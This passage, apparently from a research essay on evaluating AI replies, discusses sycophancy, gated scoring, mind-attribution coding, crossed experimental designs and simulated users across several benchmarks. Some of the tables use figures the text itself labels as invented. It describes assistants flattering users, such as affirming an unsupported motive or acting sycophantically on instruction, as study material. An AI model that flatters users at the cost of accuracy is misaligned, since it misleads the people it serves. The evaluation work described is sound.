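Fit and support have to be separate because a reply can please the user and still be wrong. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) gives contrasting examples. In one, the model reinforces the user's interpretation and recommends acting on it without acknowledging other explanations. In another, it comforts the user but keeps its assessment measured and suggests constructive next steps. Both replies accommodate the user, but only the first sacrifices accuracy. The examples come from a pilot with 48 synthetic conversations, and two of the three annotators helped write the paper, so it's unclear how reliably other people could make the distinction.

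The two earlier replies about Sarah show what the new wording changes. When the user asks for a clear answer, one reply gives a "best guess" and includes a caveat about how little evidence there is, while the other presents Sarah's envy as fact and bases its advice on that.

| Criterion | Best guess | Asserted motive |
|---|---|---|
| Old: considers more than one explanation | 0 | 0 |
| New: alternatives | Not applicable | Not applicable |
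| New: fit | 2 | 2 |
| New: support | 2 | 0 |
| New total | 4 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |

Both replies get the same score on the old criterion because each offers one explanation. They differ in how far they go beyond the evidence. If the user had started with an open question instead, the criterion for alternatives would apply and both replies would score 0 on it.

### Faults that other marks can't offset

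Half marks still seem generous for a reply that tells someone, without good evidence, that a friend is envious. The reply "I can't know what she was thinking" might get the same total, with 1 for fit and 1 for support, even though its only fault is that it's unhelpful.

One solution is a *gate*, a criterion that a reply must pass to get any marks. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) used gates in a test of 209 Chinese conversations, each 12 to 76 turns long. In one, the user mentions cat hair all over the couch early on. More than 40 turns later, the user asks for ten flowers for the home and suggests lilies, which are poisonous to cats. A reply that recommends lilies fails the gate, however good its other suggestions are.

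Every other criterion is either a hit or a miss, and has a weight *w*. If a reply passes the gate, its main score is

importance = (sum of *w* over the hits) / (sum of *w* over all criteria)

A second score, called strict accuracy, is 1 if the reply has no misses and 0 otherwise. A reply that fails the gate gets 0 on both scores. If raters of the replies about Sarah used a gate against stating an unproven motive as fact, the reply that did so would get 0, while "I can't know what she was thinking" would keep its half marks.

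Gates also lose information, because a reply with one fault scores the same as a reply with twenty. Ye and colleagues therefore used them in only three of their six task types, those where a single error makes the whole answer unusable.

One of those three types is especially relevant to users who plead for certainty, because the right reply withholds what the user asks for. In one example, the user sets out the formal conditions for quarantining a batch of medicine. None of them is met, but the user later says that a manager wants a list of quarantine actions, people responsible and customer notifications. A good reply records the facts and which conditions are still unmet, but does not produce the list. Scoring only obedience would reward a reply that did, so the new criterion for fit gives credit for explaining plainly why the model can't do as asked.

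The 22 model configurations that Ye and colleagues tested averaged between 49.8% and 64.8% on these tasks. The strongest configuration overall, GPT-5.5, had an importance score of 77.2% across all tasks but met every requirement in 41.1% of its replies.

Three judge models scored five of the six types of task and agreed closely over 77,481 decisions (kappa = 0.835). But this was agreement among models, and people only spot-checked the failures. The judges differed in strictness on tasks that call for withholding something: one judge's scores averaged 51.1% and another's 60.8%.

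### Who says what about whose mind

A gate can stop a bad reply from scoring well, but it doesn't record who had an idea. The coding scheme in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* tackles part of this problem. For every message in a conversation between a user and an assistant, it records whether the speaker attributes a mental state to themselves or to the other party. That gives four directions:

- user to self, as in "I'm feeling optimistic!"
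- user to assistant, as in "What do you think?"
- assistant to self, as in "I think that's smart"
- assistant to user, as in "It sounds like you have a great plan already"

Detailed rules settle borderline cases. For example, a user who asks "Can you tell me...?" is only requesting information, so the question doesn't count as treating the assistant as having a mind. An assistant that says "That's a wise plan" doesn't count as presenting itself as having a mind, because the sentence has no first-person marker.

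Two trained coders agreed very well. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was between 0.84 and 0.93 depending on the direction, and between 0.80 and 0.90 with the judge model added as a third rater. But this test used only 30 messages per direction, and only six or seven of the user's messages treated the assistant as having a mind, so one more or one fewer such message could change the figures noticeably.

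The scheme also produced direct evidence that a request can change a score. Assistants presented themselves as having a mind 10.9 percentage points more often after a message in which the user had treated them as having one. Users treated assistants as having a mind only 2.1 points more often after a message in which the assistant had presented itself that way. The researchers point out that "What do you think?" invites an answer in the first person, so part of the larger difference may come from assistants answering such questions. Someone who scored only the assistant's messages could mistake those answers for the assistant's own habit.

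This scheme can't score explanations of Sarah because the coders ignored anything said about third parties. An adapted version would need two more directions, user to Sarah and assistant to Sarah, and a record of which came first. It would then show that the model listed envy before the user brought it up.

Dropping codes that apply to almost every message would also help. Simulated users mentioned their own mental states in nearly every message, so the researchers left that direction out of their main analysis.

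### Whole sessions and tailor-made criteria

Some qualities are visible only over many turns. In *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025), language models acted as therapists for patients played by another model. A judge model scored each 20-turn session as a whole, from 1 to 6 on each of five qualities, including clinical competence, the relationship with the patient, and faults typical of AI, such as wordiness.

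One psychologist who read the sessions complained that the models supplied all the solutions without first asking for the patient's ideas. A rater who scored single replies could easily miss this, because each suggestion might look helpful on its own.

Four psychologists scored 60 of the sessions, and Pombal and colleagues measured how often two raters ranked a pair of models in the same order for the same patient. Pairs of psychologists agreed 53% to 76% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. The judge model agreed with individual psychologists 56% to 77% of the time. This is about as often as the psychologists agreed with each other, but that is a low standard because they often disagreed about which model had done better.

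For HealthBench, the collection of medical conversations mentioned at the start, physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation instead of using general scores for broad qualities. This let them take each request into account. For Sarah, a criterion might be "gives one explanation and mentions how little evidence there is". A grader would then not have to work out from a general rule whether the response should have included alternatives.

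DistressBench also has criteria for individual conversations, and its results suggest that judge models can agree well with clinicians when the criteria are this specific. But such criteria take a lot of work to write. Writing HealthBench's took physicians from 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). HealthBench is also narrower in scope than MindEval because, as Pombal and colleagues point out, it scores only the final reply.

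None of these designs does everything the rewritten criterion needs. Its rules for requests and credit take each conversation into account, as HealthBench does, but they are general enough to apply to new conversations without new criteria. Researchers would have to test whether raters can apply them consistently.

### Crossing the format with the request

Agreement between judges is the easiest thing to improve. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, rewrote a rubric so that judges could count features of a reply instead of estimating its quality. The spread between strong judge models' scores fell by 85%, but a weak judge hardly improved. Clearer wording therefore helps if the judge is good enough to follow it, but the judges may still be counting the wrong thing.

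Researchers can test whether a criterion's scores depend on the model or on the request by varying the format and the request independently, which statisticians call a crossed design. Two formats and two requests give four versions, all with the same facts about Sarah.

| | Open request | Request for one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Finished text | Write a paragraph on why Sarah's voice might have been flat | Write a paragraph on the most likely reason Sarah's voice was flat |
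| Conversation | The same open request, after several earlier turns | The same request for one answer, after several earlier turns |

Every version calls for a paragraph, because a list would add another difference and some judges, such as MentalLoom's, label the same words differently in a list. The earlier turns mustn't add facts about Sarah or mention possible motives, because the conversations would then contain more evidence than the finished texts.

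Researchers must also decide who writes the assistant's earlier turns. Ye and colleagues gave every model the same earlier replies in two of their six task types, which makes the comparison cleaner. In the other four, each model continued from its own earlier replies, which is closer to real use. Running the experiment both ways would show how much of a score comes from the model's earlier behaviour.

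The following numbers are invented. They are the percentages of replies that meet the old criterion when each of two models responds to 100 episodes in each version.

| | Text, open | Text, one answer | Conversation, open | Conversation, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92% | 34% | 90% | 30% |
| Model B | 76% | 52% | 75% | 50% |

In conversation, A leads by 15 points when the request is open and trails by 20 when the user asks for one answer. The size of this *interaction*, the extent to which the effect of the request depends on the model, is

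(90 − 30) − (75 − 50) = 35 points

If the samples are independent, the standard error is about 8.6 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A researcher who averaged the results of the two requests would get 60% for A and 62.5% for B and might conclude that the models hardly differ.

For finished texts, the interaction is (92 − 34) − (76 − 52), or 34 points, one point away from the interaction for conversations. In this example, the request matters much more than whether the model is writing a text or taking part in a conversation. That would support the earlier objection that models write stories in response to instructions too. But the standard error of the difference between the two interactions is about 12 points, so the true difference could easily be 20 points in either direction. Showing that the format makes no difference would take many more episodes.

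### What a change of rank means

It would be tempting to conclude from the invented results that the old criterion lacks measurement invariance. For the two requests, invariance means that

expected score, given the construct and the request = expected score, given the construct alone

Two models that consider alternatives equally well should get the same score on average, even if one receives an open request and the other has to give a single answer.

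The change of rank doesn't show whether this is true, because two explanations predict the same percentages. A may stop considering alternatives when a user wants one answer, in which case the criterion has correctly detected a weakness. Or A may consider them as carefully as before but leave them out because the user didn't want them and A follows instructions more closely than B. The criterion would then be measuring obedience in one condition and open-mindedness in the other.

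The absence of an interaction wouldn't prove invariance either. If asking for one answer lowered both models' scores by 60 points, their ranking would stay the same, but a score of 30% would still mean something different under each request.

Researchers would need another way to tell which explanations a model is considering. They could restart each conversation just after the reply and ask the model how probable each explanation is. If a model spreads its estimates over several explanations but scores low on considering alternatives, the criterion has probably missed that the model was considering them. This check is imperfect, because asking for probabilities may prompt the model to think of alternatives.

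The rewritten criteria would also help to distinguish the two accounts. They no longer score alternatives when the user asks for one answer, so alternatives can't change the ranking in those cases. If A also loses marks for support in those cases, it is claiming more than the evidence allows, and the user's request for one answer doesn't excuse that.

Huang and colleagues found a real change in model rankings in an experiment on emotional support. They scored models from 1 to 10 for advice restraint, which means not rushing to give advice when someone wants to be heard. Each model handled the same scenarios both with ordinary instructions and with an added instruction to reflect and validate, and to give advice only if asked.

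| | Ordinary instructions | Told to hold back advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.27 | 9.02 |
| GPT-5 | 5.91 | 9.32 |

GPT-4.1 scores much better under ordinary instructions, but GPT-5 scores slightly better with the added instruction. Huang and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 can hold back but usually doesn't. This interpretation is reasonable, and a developer might care about either score. A company that always includes the instruction in its product has little reason to worry about the score of 5.91 without it.

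However, the size of the change depends heavily on the judge. Two judge models from other companies scored GPT-5 at 8.1 to 8.5 under ordinary instructions, and their scores rose less than half as much. The instruction also almost restates the criterion, so a high score afterwards partly reflects how well GPT-5 follows instructions.

### Models with a fault built in

Researchers can also test criteria on models with known faults. They can instruct a model to behave badly in one particular way, then predict which scores should fall and which should stay the same.

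| Instruction to the model | Alternatives, open request | Fit, request for one answer | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| State one motive as a fact | Falls | Stays the same | Falls |
| List five equally likely explanations, whatever the user asks | Stays high | Falls | Falls once the evidence favours one of them |
| Agree with any motive the user suggests | Falls | Stays the same | Falls if the suggestion goes beyond the evidence |

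Predictions that a score will stay the same are as useful as predictions that it will change. If a model that always lists five explanations also lost marks on the criterion for alternatives, that criterion would be measuring something besides alternatives, perhaps a general impression of a bad answer.

Huang and colleagues ran this kind of test on their own rubric. They prompted models to have known faults and confirmed 13 of 16 predictions about how the rubric would rank them. This is encouraging, but the three failures are worth investigating because each could mean that a criterion doesn't work as intended or that a model didn't follow its instruction.

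The experiments on attributing minds included a similar check. Instructing the assistant to be sycophantic raised the share of messages in which it presented itself as having a mind by 15.2 percentage points, but didn't noticeably change how often users treated it as having one. Since the instructions did change the assistant's behavior, a weak manipulation is unlikely to explain the lack of a noticeable change in users.

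Researchers can also build the fault into a single reply. Ye and colleagues checked the scoring program for one type of task in their test by using answers that deserved full marks and versions with specific errors added. For the replies about Sarah, a researcher could take the best guess and delete only "but one flat sentence isn't much to go on". This should lower the score for support but not the score for fit.

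A fault added on purpose tends to be easier to detect than one a model picks up in training. Like the mismatched profiles in the study by Epifani and colleagues, it can show that a criterion catches obvious failures, but not whether it catches subtle ones. Instructions may also dictate the wording that raters look for. In the experiments on attributing minds, a more supportive style lowered the assistant's references to its own mind by 8.6 points, but the instructions for that style had included saying nothing about the assistant's own feelings.

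### When a fitted criterion becomes an excuse

Critics could object that criteria fitted to each request make it too easy to excuse a bad answer. If a model names one motive, someone can always argue that the user wanted one. HealthBench's approach is especially open to this objection, because whoever writes a conversation's criteria could tailor them to an answer they already like.

Setting the criteria before seeing any answers is a good defence. Ye and colleagues settled the correct answer and the scoring for each task before they added distracting turns or used models' results to select tasks. A grader can do the same on a smaller scale by recording the request before reading the reply. The criterion for support is another safeguard because it applies whatever the request.

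Revisions also need a safeguard against fitting single examples. In *GrowLoop*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly revise a rubric until its scores matched those of human experts. When an example prompted a change, they kept the change only if it also resolved other disagreements of the same type. They also required a deletion for every addition, to keep the rubric from accumulating special cases. A rule like this could have helped the researchers who adapted the Reflective Functioning Scale for therapy sessions, who usually changed a marker or two without adding the missing distinction between demand and permit questions.

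No rule will remove all disagreement about fit. Lin and colleagues had three experts rate 712 replies as fatal, poor or good, and all three agreed on only 364 (51.1%). They disagreed, for example, about whether a reply should offer advice and about what the user was feeling. A short reply may seem cold to one expert and respectful to another.

Lin and colleagues therefore required their judge model to match the experts only where all three agreed. Where the experts disagreed, its verdict only had to be reasonable. This avoids treating one expert's taste as the truth, but it limits the strict test to the clearer cases. The judge reached 86.0% agreement on the same replies that had guided the revisions, so it might do worse on new ones.

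### Comparing models that faced different requests

Flexible criteria can also make scores harder to compare, because two models may be scored on different things. This isn't a problem if both models receive the same requests, since the request alone determines when alternatives count, and therefore which criteria are left out.

In live conversation, models can influence the requests they get. A vague model may provoke more users into saying "just tell me which one it was", and so avoid being scored on alternatives. The mix of requests can even reverse a comparison. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that model A earns 80% of the available marks on open requests and 60% on requests for one answer, while model B earns 75% and 55%. A is better at both. But if 80% of A's requests and only 20% of B's are for one answer, the overall scores are

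A: 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 60 = 64%

B: 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 55 = 71%

Researchers can correct this by scoring each type of request separately and combining the results with the same weights for every model. With equal weights, A gets 70% and B gets 65%. They should also publish the separate scores, because developers whose users mostly want quick answers may prefer different weights.

Converting each task's score to a percentage makes it easier to combine tasks with different numbers of criteria. Ye and colleagues did this before averaging because the tasks they scored had between 3 and 176 criteria, and the longest checklists would otherwise have dominated the result.

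A single score from a fixed rubric may be less informative than it looks, because an average can hide a large change in one quality. In the scores from Huang and colleagues' main judge, advice restraint changed the most between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, falling by 2.44 points, but the average of all nine qualities fell by only 0.32.

### Simulated users make mistakes too

Testing criteria over whole conversations usually requires simulated users, because recruiting people for thousands of sessions takes too long. The psychologists who worked on MindEval found its simulated patients too easy to work with, because they shared information readily and accepted suggestions at once. Tests with such patients might therefore fail to catch a model that pushes one explanation too hard, since the patients don't object.

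The model that simulates the user can affect results more than the model under test. In the experiments on attributing minds, the share of user messages that treated the assistant as having a mind ranged from 17.8% to 52.9% across the models that played the user, but only from 32.2% to 35.4% across the models that played the assistant. Giving simulated users an anxious attachment style raised the share by 24 percentage points when Claude Haiku 5.5 played them, but by 1.6 points when GPT-6.1 Sol did.

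Rankings can be more stable. When Pombal and colleagues replaced the model that played the patients, 86% of the pairs of therapist models stayed in the same order. The 12 therapist models form 66 pairs, so about nine pairs switched order. Some of those switches may have come from random variation between runs.

Scripted messages avoid these problems, but they can't respond to what the model has just written, as in MentalLoom. A sensible compromise is to use scripts for the crossed design, where the requests must be identical, and several simulators for longer conversations. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* recommends reporting results for each simulator separately and testing directly whether they differ.

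Several simulators can still share the same fault. In an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, cited in that study, the AI's own characteristics mattered much more to real users than to simulated ones. If that holds more widely, tests with simulated users will tend to understate the differences between models, and running more simulations won't correct the error.
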